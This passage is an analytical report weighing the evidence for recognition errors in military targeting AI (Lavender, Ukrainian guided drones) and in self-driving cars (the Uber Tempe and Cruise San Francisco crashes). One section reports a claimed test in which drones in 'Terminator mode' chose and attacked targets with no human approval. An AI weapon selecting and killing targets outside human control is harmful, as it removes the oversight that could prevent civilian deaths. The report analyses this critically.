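One of the soldiers in *NAZA* recalled a strike that killed two young girls at home after their father had gone out and left his phone behind. *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* does not report which software, if any, the army used to locate him. Whoever ordered the strike seems to have assumed he was with his phone.

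Lavender's output contributed to civilian deaths even when it identified a militant correctly. An officer whom Abraham calls A. gave the example of a house with one Hamas member and ten other people, most of them women and children. If Lavender was right about the man, no improvement in the software would have prevented the other ten deaths. Ben Daniel argues that accurate targeting is not the same as restraint, and that AI made killing on this scale possible by supplying the targets. GRIP says more cautiously that the destruction might have been the same without AI, since nobody can observe what would have happened. Abraham's sources support Ben Daniel on the junior militants, whom the army could hardly have listed by hand in a few weeks. They don't show that the army would have dropped fewer bombs without AI. One source said that it also bombed high-rises for "deterrence", which did not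 require a list of names.

On the five-part test, the evidence is good enough to call it probable, in the ATSB's sense, that the army used a learned model to mark people, despite the denial. People who used the model, including one who defended it, said it made errors. There is testimony that these errors contributed to deaths, but no documented case. The officers' explanations for the errors (loose training labels, shared names, phones that changed hands) are more specific than most of what anyone has said about Maven. But no one has published a test of these explanations, such as retraining the model without the civil defence workers in its training data to see whether it stops flagging such workers.

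The 10 per cent figure is the closest thing to an error rate for a learned targeting system in war, because it at least came from a random sample of marked people. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully judge the claims, including +972's, unless the military gives full access to its systems. That is true of the claims about deaths, but checking the 10 per cent figure would require much less. If the army kept a record of the check, that one document could show how many names the staff examined, which cut-off they used and what they counted as an error.

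## What do Ukraine's AI-guided drones show about recognition errors?

Lavender and Maven help people find targets. Most of the AI on Ukrainian attack drones steers the drone over the last stretch of its flight, after a pilot has chosen a target. Its makers claim that it raises the share of drones that hit from about one in five to four in five. But most of the evidence concerns this steering, which is a different task from recognising a target.

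### Three meanings of "AI drone"

The usual weapon is a first-person-view drone, or FPV, a small quadcopter with an explosive charge that a pilot flies by watching its camera feed. An FPV described as an AI drone may have any of three levels of autonomy.

At the lowest level, software holds a lock on a target the pilot picked. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study based on dozens of interviews, describes this on VGI-9, a widely used system. The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target on the video and switches on the lock. The onboard computer then flies the final descent. The pilot can still nudge the drone towards the thinner armour of a tank while the radio link works, and the drone continues on its own if jamming cuts the link.

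At the middle level, software recognises types of object and shows the pilot what it has found. The German newspaper Bild found boxes around possible targets in strike videos from a Ukrainian National Guard corps, according to benborges.xyz's *Ukrainian one-way attack drones adopt AI-assisted targeting while keeping humans in control* (2025). A kit called ZIR can identify infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks. A person is still supposed to decide whether to attack.

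At the highest level, software chooses the target. A person still decides where to send the drone and what it may attack, but nobody sees or approves the particular person or vehicle it selects. Only this level meets the usual definition of an autonomous weapon.

| | Holds a lock | Recognises for the pilot | Chooses alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the target | The pilot | The pilot, with the software's help | The software, within limits somebody set |
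| Typical error | The lock slides to something nearby | A wrong label, or no label on a real target | An attack on the wrong thing, with nobody to stop it |
| Use by late 2026 | Wide, on both sides | Routine in some units | One claimed test, plus narrow versions |

Image locks have spread quickly. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half of one per cent of the nearly two million drones it contracted that year. By the end of 2025, one company, NORDA Dynamics, had supplied frontline units with more than 50,000 guidance modules, according to the New York Times journalist Chivers in *Ukrainian Drones* (2025). Axe (2026) writes in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that longer-range fixed-wing drones followed, and that they were hitting Russian supply convoys from the spring of 2026. Pavlov and Hunder (2025) reported for Reuters, in *Ukrainian Drones Use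 AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, that Russia uses image locks too. But at the end of 2025, drones under full human control were still far more common and caused most battlefield wounds.

Drones that search for their own targets are much rarer. Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026) explains that cheap attack drones usually can't do this because their cameras are too crude and their flights too short, so separate scout drones find the targets. The line between human and machine targeting is blurred, though. A Ukrainian company called X-Drone has trained software to look for a stationary target, such as an oil-storage tank, and hit it without a pilot, but a person chooses the type of target.

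### How a lock slips

A tracker without machine learning stores the patch of pixels that the pilot marked, called a template, and compares it with the next video frame at many slightly shifted positions. One common measure of the mismatch at a shift of *u* pixels across and *v* pixels down is the sum of the squared differences over the patch:

D(u, v) = Σ [frame(x + u, y + v) − template(x, y)]²

The tracker moves to the position where D is smallest. But a truck grows and turns on the screen as the drone approaches, so the software has to keep updating its template. One way is to blend nine parts old template with one part new picture in each frame.

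If the truck passes behind a tree for ten frames, a third of a second of ordinary video, ten rounds of blending leave 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, of the original template, and the other 65 per cent is tree. When the truck comes out, the drone may keep following the tree, a tracking failure that does not come from a learned model.

Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes guidance modules, says his neural networks now deal with this problem. He told the Kyiv Independent (*AI drones in Ukraine*) that they recognise the target as it passes through shadows or treelines instead of locking on to a set of pixels. This should reduce drift, but a network that has learned what trucks look like could lock on to a different truck after its target passes through trees.

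A pilot known as Mex told Pavlov and Hunder something similar. He said his guidance system had been trained on motorcycles, cars and other objects, so if he set the aiming point two or three kilometres out, the software would adjust to the car. This helps when there is one car, but when there are two, the software may determine which one the drone hits even though the pilot believes he chose. So the distinction between holding a lock and recognising a target is less clear than the table suggests, and it depends on what is inside each module.

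### Who reports the hit rates

The CSIS study reports that the share of successful strikes rose "from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent". Its evidence is that several interviewees from Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed with the figures. It does not list the strikes or give the number of launches.

The study also concludes that guidance makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed. That fits a starting success rate of 20 per cent, but from 10 per cent the rise would be seven- or eightfold. The study reports that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time without guidance, and compared with them the gain is 1.4 to 2.7 times.

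Azhnyuk's figures are similar. He told the Kyiv Independent that one brigade using his products had gone from 20 per cent to 80 per cent, but called the results preliminary. CSIS also interviewed him, so the two claims may not be independent. DroneXL (2026) reports that a sales pamphlet for the Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, promises direct hits more than 70 per cent of the time.

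Euromaidan Press' *Forbes: Ukrainian AI drones claim 80% hit rate* also reports a less favourable view from "Michael", who commands a National Guard drone unit called Typhoon. He said that his unit had tested such a system a couple of times with inconclusive results, and that a skilled pilot with good equipment could also reach an 80 per cent hit rate. A couple of tests is very little evidence, but he was not selling the technology.

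It is also hard to count hits. In 2024 a NORDA executive told Reuters that his company could not always confirm its strikes visually, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Suppose a company launches 100 drones, sees 40 hit and 10 miss, and loses video from the other 50. Its hit rate is 80 per cent if it counts only the attacks it saw, but 40 per cent if it counts every unseen drone as a miss. Both methods are honest, so readers need to know which one a company used to interpret its hit rate.

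All of these figures date from 2025 or earlier. The drones' software and Russian countermeasures have changed since then, so the figures are a poor guide to how well the drones do now.

### Why a hit rate says little about recognition

A remote-controlled drone has to keep its link long enough for the pilot to fly it in, and then the pilot has to fly well. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the hit rate:

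P(hit) = P(control lasts) × P(hit, if control lasts)

If a drone unit's control link survives one approach in five and its pilots then hit three times in four, its hit rate is 0.2 × 0.75, or 15 per cent, the middle of the lower CSIS range. If the unit added guidance that only kept the drones flying when the link dropped, control would last through every approach. The drones would still hit three times in four, so the hit rate would be 75 per cent, the middle of the higher range.

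| | Control lasts | Hits if control lasts | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot alone | 20% | 75% | 15% |
| Guidance that flies as well as the pilot | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Guidance that flies worse than the pilot | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The whole reported improvement could therefore come from overcoming jamming, with no gain in recognition. The last row shows that guidance could more than triple the hit rate even if it flew worse than the pilots it replaced. Technicians who work with these weapons told Chivers that AI-enhanced drones tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. Both their account and the higher hit rates can be true where jamming is heavy.

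These numbers are invented, and real guidance probably also improves the flying. The CSIS study mentions signal delays of two to three seconds, which make a fast vehicle very hard to hit by hand. But the published rates don't show how much each benefit contributes.

A hit rate also doesn't measure whether the target was the right one. If one in ten of the targets pilots choose is a decoy, on average 7.5 of every 75 hits destroy a decoy. Software that spotted every decoy and sent those drones to real vehicles would save a lot of ammunition, but the hit rate would still be 75 per cent. A drone that flew perfectly into a friendly vehicle could also count as a hit. Hit rates also leave out the vehicles that nobody noticed, so they don't measure recall.

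The CSIS study adds that guided drones need only one or two attempts per target instead of eight or nine. This nearly restates the difference in hit rates, because a unit needs about seven drones per hit on average at a 15 per cent hit rate and between one and two at 75 per cent.

### What is known about the recognition itself

Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, told the Kyiv Independent that Ukrainian drone software can distinguish a tank from a person but cannot tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. This is the most important limit, and training on more pictures of tanks won't remove it. Bondar attributed part of the problem to the footage, most of which comes from cheap analogue cameras.

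This weakness does limited damage while a pilot picks the target, because he can use what he knows about the area, such as where his own side's trenches are. It would matter immediately if the software picked the target. ZIR's vehicle categories have the same problem, since the label "minivan" can be correct whether the driver is delivering shells or taking his family out of a town.

Decoys also cause errors, and accounts disagree about whether software is better than people at spotting them. Bondar's study includes a claim that AI software can see through decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but it also lists decoys, such as inflatable tanks, among the most pressing problems for target recognition because they confuse both algorithms and operators. Breaking Defense reports that machine-vision algorithms have proved easier to deceive than people. Showing the same decoys to the software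 and to pilots and counting the mistakes each makes could settle the disagreement.

The Avengers, a team in Ukraine's defence ministry, keep a set of test images that developers' models have not trained on, including tanks in unusual colours, in bushes and under anti-drone nets. Testing a model on these images can measure both its precision and its recall. CSIS describes the set but does not publish any model's results.

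In 2026 Russian crews began painting vivid stripes on their vehicles. UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) quotes lab researcher Todd Humphreys as saying that the paint makes vehicles look unlike the images the software trained on. People gave the same explanation for Maven's trouble with tanks in the snow. Humphreys expected any one pattern to work only briefly, until engineers retrained the software on thousands of striped vehicles.

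The stripes may not protect a vehicle from every drone, because a pilot can still see a striped truck and lock on to it. Michael found that his system could hold a lock only when the target stood out clearly from the background, so a simple pixel tracker might do better against bold stripes. Russian crews evidently think the paint is worth the trouble, but their use of it doesn't show how many drones it has fooled.

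The clearest account of a failure comes from a demonstration in western Ukraine that the Kyiv Independent watched. A reconnaissance drone photographed the practice target, a parked civilian car, and sent the pictures to a cheap attack drone, which used its own camera to find its way to the car. Light rain blurred the attack drone's lens, which probably caused it to wander off course for about 20 minutes before correcting itself. But the software may have lost its route rather than misidentified the car, and nobody repeated the flight in dry weather to check whether rain was the cause.

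Tests in favorable conditions show less about recognition errors. Chivers watched one of NORDA's drones chase a black SUV across farmland for half an hour, and the driver never escaped it. He noted that the flights were in daylight, with no branches or power lines in the way and no other vehicles for the software to confuse with the target.

CSIS does report one false-alarm figure, but for a system that uses sound instead of pictures. Zvook is a network of microphones whose software separates drones and missiles from cars, birds and people, with a false-positive rate of 1.6 per cent. If this is the share of alerts that are false, almost all its alerts are correct. If it is the share of harmless sounds that trigger an alert, 10,000 passing cars and birds would produce about 160 false alarms, which could outnumber the real drones on a quiet night.

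### The "Terminator mode" claim

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist published an article that the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) lists as *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, made the claim to the magazine at an event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy.

In 2024, ten quadcopters in "Terminator mode" flew to the front line near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar to attack whatever they found in a given area, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). They had no video feed and no link to a pilot. Niles reports in *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* that Kokhanovskyy's company later sent piloted drones to look, which found two dead soldiers and a destroyed truck. Kokhanovskyy said the company had not repeated the trial.

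Ukrainian military officials did not answer the magazine's questions, and Kyiv had not confirmed the test by August 2026, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Gerald Mako, who wrote the article, thinks Kyiv is unlikely to confirm it, since Ukraine officially has no weapons that choose their own targets. He adds that drones without a data link may leave few logs or videos, so an investigator would have little to examine.

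One reason to believe Kokhanovskyy is that he described something Ukrainian rules forbid, which would be an odd thing to invent at an embassy event. But he makes drones, and the story advertises what they can do. Other officials at the event said the government was talking to companies about relaxing the rules, so he may also have wanted to influence that discussion.

If the story is true, a machine chose and killed people, but that would show very little about how well it recognizes targets. Ten drones flew out, and the scouts found three targets that had been hit. The other drones may have hit the same three, crashed, or attacked something that wasn't a target, such as a bush. Many other weapons were killing soldiers and destroying trucks on that part of the front, so without pictures from just before the attack it is hard to be sure that these drones caused all the damage.

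The order to attack everything makes recognition errors hard to define, because the software does not have to tell a soldier from a farmer. If it had killed a farmer, it would have followed its instructions, and the operators would be at fault for sending it. The only clear recognition errors would be attacking something that was neither a person nor a vehicle, or failing to notice a person who was there.

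According to Tom's Hardware, an academic quoted by New Scientist concluded that the test must have shown that keeping humans involved works better. That is possible, but the company might also have stopped using the mode because of the ban, or because using it again would have raised questions.

Later accounts have made the evidence look stronger than it is. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), published two days after the New Scientist article, says a manufacturer "has confirmed" the killings, but then adds "if true". OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), an AI-generated summary in its incident monitor, calls the test the first confirmed case. All of these accounts depend on Kokhanovskyy. It is also uncertain whether the test was the first case. Newshub's *Drones that kill without human input already used in conflicts* (2021) noted an unconfirmed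 claim about Turkish-made drones in Libya in 2020, though it was unclear whether anybody died.

### Applying the five-part test

Learned models are certainly used in this war, since manufacturers, pilots and officials all describe them. To show that one guided a particular strike, investigators would have to know which module the drone carried and its software version.

General Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, has also given good general evidence of error, saying publicly that AI is in use almost everywhere and can make mistakes. Michael's tests and the flight in the rain are more specific, but neither involved software mistaking a harmless object for a target.

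The evidence that errors contributed to harm is weakest. When a lock slips, the drone is usually wasted. If a pilot locks on to the wrong vehicle and the software follows it, the pilot has made the recognition error. Software could contribute to the death of a civilian or a friendly soldier by jumping to the wrong person after the pilot handed over control, or by drawing a mistaken box that the pilot trusted. Bondar's remarks about soldiers and civilians make both easy to imagine, but they describe what the software can't do, not an actual incident.

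There are plausible explanations for the recognition errors, but less evidence about the harm they cause. Shadows, low contrast, rain and unfamiliar paint could all be responsible, and Azhnyuk says his newer networks hold their targets better through shadows. A fair test of his claim would fly the old and new software against the same vehicles on the same route. The public figures don't show how often recognition errors happen, because they count hits, and a drone can hit something it has misidentified.

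Better counts of recognition errors would be hard to make because a successful attack drone destroys its camera and computer. Guidance also matters most after jamming cuts the video, so pilots have the poorest record of the attacks in which the software had the most control. Sometimes a second drone films the attack. One filmed a Bumblebee that lost its signal and then hit a building near the Russian border, but Chivers could not tell whether the explosion hurt anyone inside.

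People who build AI-guided drones have seen far more of their errors than the public has, and at least one still uses self-driving cars as evidence. Andriy Chulyk, a co-founder of the Ukrainian drone-software company Sine Engineering, told the Kyiv Independent that his firm was not pursuing full autonomy. He cited Tesla, which he said had worked on self-driving for ten years with colossal resources and still had no product that a person could be sure of. He may have chosen Tesla only because readers would know it, or because he couldn't discuss drone failures.

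## What do self-driving investigations establish?

Investigators have been able to read the logs of crashed Teslas, which gives Chulyk's Tesla example an advantage over most drone failures. In May 2016 Joshua Brown died in Florida when his car, running on the Autopilot driver-assistance software, drove under a truck crossing the road. According to *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, in Issues in Science and Technology, a Tesla engineer helped the NTSB extract the car's data. The data showed that Brown had touched the steering wheel eight times in 37 and a half minutes. It also showed that the software had not detected the truck, but an NTSB staff member said it was "not sufficient to let us know why".

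Two later investigations established more about what the software detected and what the car did next, with events timed to fractions of a second. One concerned an Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, and the other a driverless taxi that dragged a woman along a San Francisco street in 2023.

### Tempe: a pedestrian whose label kept changing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental driving software hit her at 39 mph. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a log of how the software labelled her before the impact, in which "other" meant an unknown object.

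| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travels along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two predictions above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travels along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
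| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors first detected her when the car was about 350 feet away, and the software tracked her until the impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and it did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before it happened.

The changing labels mattered because of how the software predicted movement. To calculate which way something is going, a program needs at least two positions:

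velocity = (latest position − earlier position) ÷ time between them

Whenever the label changed, Uber's software treated the woman as a new object and stopped using her earlier positions. It could not calculate a velocity from one position, so it predicted that she would stay still. When a label lasted long enough, the software combined her recent positions with a typical goal for that type of object. For a vehicle or bicycle in a lane, the goal was to travel along the lane, so the software predicted that she would move up the road beside the car while she was walking across it. It had no built-in goal of crossing for pedestrians outside crosswalks. It could have predicted the crossing from her movement, but only if it had kept labelling her as a pedestrian.

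The failure was partly a recognition error and partly a result of design. "Bicycle" was nearly right for a woman pushing a bicycle. A program that kept her earlier positions each time the label changed could have calculated that she was crossing. More training pictures might have made the labels more consistent, but discarding the positions was a choice by Uber's engineers. They had also programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking because they feared false alarms, and the car never braked hard.

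After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's old positions and to allow for people crossing anywhere. In a simulation, a version from September 2018 labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the impact and braked in time. This supports the explanation, although Uber ran the simulation itself and had changed several things at once. The NTSB's report does not explain why the earlier software classified her as a vehicle, beyond calling object identification "a challenging task".

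### The safety driver

Uber employed a safety driver to watch the road and take over if the software failed. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause of the crash. Her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She looked up about a second before impact. The board estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, which would probably have been enough.

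The driver told investigators that she had been using the tablet on which drivers reported unusual events. The tablet's records showed that she had not touched it in the 19 minutes before the crash. Without those records and the camera inside the car, the investigators would have had only her account of what she had been doing.

The camera had been filming drivers, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against using phones. In the autumn of 2017 Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one.

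The NTSB cited research showing that people notice fewer of a system's failures when the failures are rare. That makes it hard to calculate how much safety a human supervisor adds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software fails once in 10,000 encounters with pedestrians and the driver misses one failure in ten. The car then hits somebody once in 100,000 encounters. If engineers make the software ten times more reliable but the driver then misses nine failures in ten, the car hits somebody about once in 111,000 encounters, which is only slightly less often than before.

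The software contributed to the pedestrian's death even though the driver was inattentive. Under the ATSB's definition, a crash can have several contributing factors, and the car would probably have slowed down if the software had classified the pedestrian and predicted her path correctly. The NTSB criticised Uber for failing to manage the risk from these software limitations. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, which shared a radar frequency with Uber's own system. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with that braking on, varying how the pedestrian walked, and the car avoided her in 17. But the simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

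### San Francisco: hit, lost and dragged

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023, a woman entered a crosswalk against the signal. She passed in front of a Cruise car as it pulled away from the lights, then stopped in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human-driven Nissan hit her there and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then drove another 20 feet with her underneath.

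In the report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator after a robotaxi crash, the law firm Quinn Emanuel examines what Cruise told officials, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examines the technical causes. Koopman (2024) merged their timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and checked their conclusions against the combined timeline.

The car's software had used machine learning to predict that the woman would be out of the car's lane by the time the car reached her. The prediction was correct, and the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still in the lane. Koopman objects that California's road rules require drivers to slow down for someone in a crosswalk. Then, 4.8 seconds before the car hit her, the software predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that could collide. But it checked only for collisions with the Cruise car, not for collisions between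 other road users.

The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. Cruise's software lost track of her within a second, then recovered and lost her again several times. She landed in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before the second impact, and the software sent the brake command about half a second later. Exponent allows a human driver at least 1.1 seconds to react to such a hazard, so the software reacted faster than a person would, but too late to avoid hitting her.

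Whether the car could have avoided her is disputed. Exponent calculated that braking 0.78 seconds before the impact would have prevented it, and Koopman concludes that the car had time to stop. It had time only if it braked the instant she landed, or if its software had already reacted to the Nissan crash. Exponent itself concludes that even reacting to the Nissan crash might not have prevented the impact. That is hard to reconcile with its calculation, since the Nissan crash came two seconds before the last moment when braking would have worked.

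The evidence that software errors caused the dragging is much stronger. The software classified the collision as a side impact, and it was programmed to pull over after a side impact instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the software rejected that position because a lane edge was mislabelled on its digital map. The car moved off about a twentieth of a second after stopping, and staff at a remote centre connected to it only after it had started moving again. It stopped again because a wheel was slipping against the woman's legs, and otherwise might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

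Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports Exponent's finding that the car accurately detected, classified and tracked the pedestrian, but this was true only until shortly after the Nissan hit her. Exponent also found that the software's intermittent labelling of her did not contribute to the dragging, because after a collision it treated everything except vehicles as it would a pedestrian. The software had her position wrong, partly because the car's own body blocked its laser range-finders' view near the bumper. One camera showed her legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but never labelled them. Even perfect labels would therefore not have prevented the dragging unless the software also had her position right.

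In Koopman's timeline, the software predicted 7.7 seconds before the collision that the woman would cross the car's lane, but it predicted a collision only 0.41 seconds before impact. The car sped up while she was in front of it, when the software had not yet predicted a collision. Cummings writes instead that the car predicted the collision at least seven seconds in advance and sped up anyway.

### Getting the San Francisco records

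By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise staff then met regulators and city officials and tried to play them a 45-second video of the whole crash. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept the officials from seeing it properly. Cruise did not point out the dragging, and it gave journalists a shorter video that ended before its car hit her.

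On 24 October California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because, it said, Cruise had not disclosed the dragging. Cruise says that it hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel after the suspension. The firm read more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, but not the regulators, and found no evidence of intent to mislead. Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included both General Motors and Cruise, and that its report contains nothing about General Motors' internal discussions. Exponent's technical report was published with whole pages blacked out to protect business secrets.

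The two crashes meet the five-part test to different degrees, partly because of the records available.

| | Tempe | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Uber's system relied on machine learning; the NTSB does not specify which components | Exponent identifies machine learning in the path prediction |
| Error | Wrong labels and paths, from Uber's sensor data | Lost track and wrong type of impact, from the car's data and cameras |
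| Contribution | Yes, together with the safety driver's inattention, from the interior camera and phone records | Yes for the dragging; disputed for the first impact |
| Mechanism | Known for the predicted paths, unknown for the labels | Known in outline; details blacked out |
| Rate | Earlier crashes counted, but not labelling errors | One pedestrian injury in more than five million miles, by Cruise's count |

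The NTSB could check the car's speed and braking against Volvo's separate recorders, but the labels came only from Uber. In San Francisco, a contractor's photographs from that night showed a trail of blood, which would have revealed the dragging even without the car's data.

Cruise's five million miles don't give a useful rate of pedestrian injuries, because one injury is too few. If such injuries happen at random, with *m* expected over that distance, the chance of none is exp(−*m*) and the chance of exactly one is *m* × exp(−*m*). By the usual 95 per cent standard, seeing one injury is compatible with values of *m* from about 0.025 to 5.6. The true rate could therefore be anything from one injury in 200 million miles to one in 900,000. Even an exact injury rate would leave out the times the software lost track of a pedestrian without hurting her.

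### Half of the crashes from false detections?

In Cummings's breakdown of the 2023 crashes in California, possible false detections made up 50 per cent, though this figure is the least certain. Unexpected actions by others made up 33 per cent, missed detections 10 per cent and planning mistakes 7 per cent.

She compares the 50 per cent of self-driving crashes in which another vehicle hits the car from behind with about 30 per cent of human crashes. So the false-detection group, in which the cars supposedly brake for nothing, seems to consist of rear-end crashes. But being hit from behind does not show that the car made a false detection, because it might have braked for a real child or been stopped at a red light.

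The comparison with human drivers doesn't settle the matter either, because a higher share of rear-end crashes can mean more phantom braking or fewer other crashes. If human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance and are hit from behind in 30 of them, a self-driving car that is also hit from behind 30 times over that distance but has only 30 other crashes is safer, even though rear-end crashes make up half of its total.

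Crashes per mile would distinguish between these explanations. Cummings, a former senior adviser at the US road-safety regulator, wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that self-driving cars have about twice the human rate of rear-end collisions. If she meant the rate per mile, the cars do get hit from behind more often. But the article gives no mileage, and in her 2026 paper "rate" means a share of crashes.

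She also reports that experts at first blamed people for following the cars too closely. She replies that the number of reports has kept growing, including 758 complaints to the regulator about phantom braking in two Tesla models by May 2022. Those complaints are good evidence that drivers experience unexplained braking, but they don't identify the cause, and their number could have grown because more Teslas were on the road. The cause is also unclear in Uber's earlier record. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the car from behind. The NTSB doesn't say whether the cars were braking in those cases, or why.

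A car can also brake needlessly for something real. In June 2022 a Cruise taxi's software correctly detected an oncoming car but wrongly predicted that it would turn. The taxi stopped halfway through a left turn, and the oncoming car hit it.

Cummings rightly calls the detections "possible". An accurate count would require the log of what the software detected before each stop and the video from the same moment. Companies have both, but until outsiders see them, 50 per cent is only the share of crashes that might involve a false detection.

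The other groups are also hard to separate. Cummings uses the San Francisco crash as her main example of unexpected actions by others, which fits the Nissan's part in it. But the dragging came from a lost track, a misclassified impact and a map error, none of which another driver caused. Missed detections are hard to separate from other failures too. Cummings's examples include Waymo cars that ran into poles, gates and flooded roads, but in March 2023 a Cruise car hit the back of an articulated bus that its laser range-finder had detected. Cruise blamed a faulty model that estimated where the back would be from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and rejected the laser data.

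### The driving record in 2026

A regulator's 2021 order still requires US companies to report crashes that happen while their cars are driving themselves, though the agency relaxed some of the terms in 2025. Cruise had to report on the San Francisco crash after one day, ten days and 30 days, and Smith notes that the 30-day report mentioned the dragging.

Crash reports miss errors that don't end in a crash. Waymo had to recall all its self-driving vehicles because they kept driving around stopped school buses. Cummings writes that nobody had been hurt, but the manoeuvre is illegal because children may be crossing. The error affected the whole fleet, unlike a single human driver's bad habit.

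Waymo has the best evidence that the cars have improved. Its researchers have published comparisons, covering more than 50 million driverless miles, in which its cars had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. These comparisons are better evidence of overall safety than Cummings's percentages because they account for distance. But Waymo made them itself, and the human figures need adjusting because people don't report every minor crash to the police.

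Fifty million miles of driving is enough to compare injuries but not deaths. Human drivers in the United States have roughly 1.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as the average human driver would therefore have an average of 0.6 fatal crashes in 50 million miles, and about a 55 per cent chance, exp(−0.6), of having none. A record with no fatal crashes over that distance would be very little evidence that the fleet was safer.

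Because the cars rely on remote operators, Cummings rejects any claim that AI drives better than people. It makes little difference to passengers whether the software or the operators prevent crashes, since the injury rate is the same. But it matters a great deal for judging how reliable the learned perception is. A low crash rate could come from software that rarely errs or from people who catch its errors, and the published rates don't separate the two.

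Uber's changes after Tempe are weaker evidence of improvement, but they concern the software directly. Uber told the NTSB that removing the delay before emergency braking had not caused more false alarms. At the time, it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, where fewer things could go wrong than at 45 mph in Tempe. Cummings accepts that companies improve their software after every crash. Her figures come from 2023, so they are weak evidence of how often today's cars brake unnecessarily.

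Competing companies also keep what they learn from crashes private. Cummings writes that sharing accident reports was key to solving problems with the autonomy introduced in commercial aviation in the 1990s. Readers of a self-driving crash report can learn that a car missed a gate, but not which network missed it, what pictures engineers had trained that network on, or whether a rival's cars would miss the same gate.

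Most of the driving has also taken place in a few cities, especially San Francisco. In *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Cummings warns that a fleet that moves to a city with different buses may start to misjudge them. Long practice on one road doesn't guarantee safety there either. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, and its safety drivers told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks.

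## Does the military evidence now outweigh the self-driving evidence?

Across the combat reports and the car investigations, the five-part test gives these results:

| Case | Presence | Error | Contribution to harm | Mechanism | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven's detectors | Yes | Yes, according to insiders | Unknown | Partly known: unfamiliar scenes, better after retraining | Percentages without counts |
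| Barisha | Yes, from one book | None reported | Probable, by a correct detection | No error to explain | None |
| Al-Qaim | In the wave of strikes | None reported | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Minab | Maven yes, a learned model unknown | Old record | Staff reportedly relied on Maven to catch it | Known for the record only | None |
| Somalia | In the country | Many, none tied to a strike | Mixed up with looser rules | Unknown | Deaths per strike only |
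| Lavender | Probable, despite the denial | Yes, according to users | Testimony, no documented case | Plausible, untested | About 10% of one sample |
| Ukrainian guided drones | Yes | Yes, few details | No documented case | Plausible, untested | Hit rates only |
| "Terminator mode" test | One maker's claim | None reported | Deaths claimed, no error | No error to explain | None |
| US Air Force test | Yes, outside combat | Yes | No harm | Probable, not isolated | About 75% wrong, no counts |
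| Tempe crash | Yes | Yes, from logs | Yes, with the driver's inattention | Known for the paths, not the labels | None for labelling errors |
| San Francisco crash | Yes, in the path prediction | Yes, from logs | Yes for the dragging | Known in outline | One injury, too few to use |
| California crashes, 2023 | Yes | Possible in half | Unclear | Mostly unknown | Shares of crashes, not per mile |

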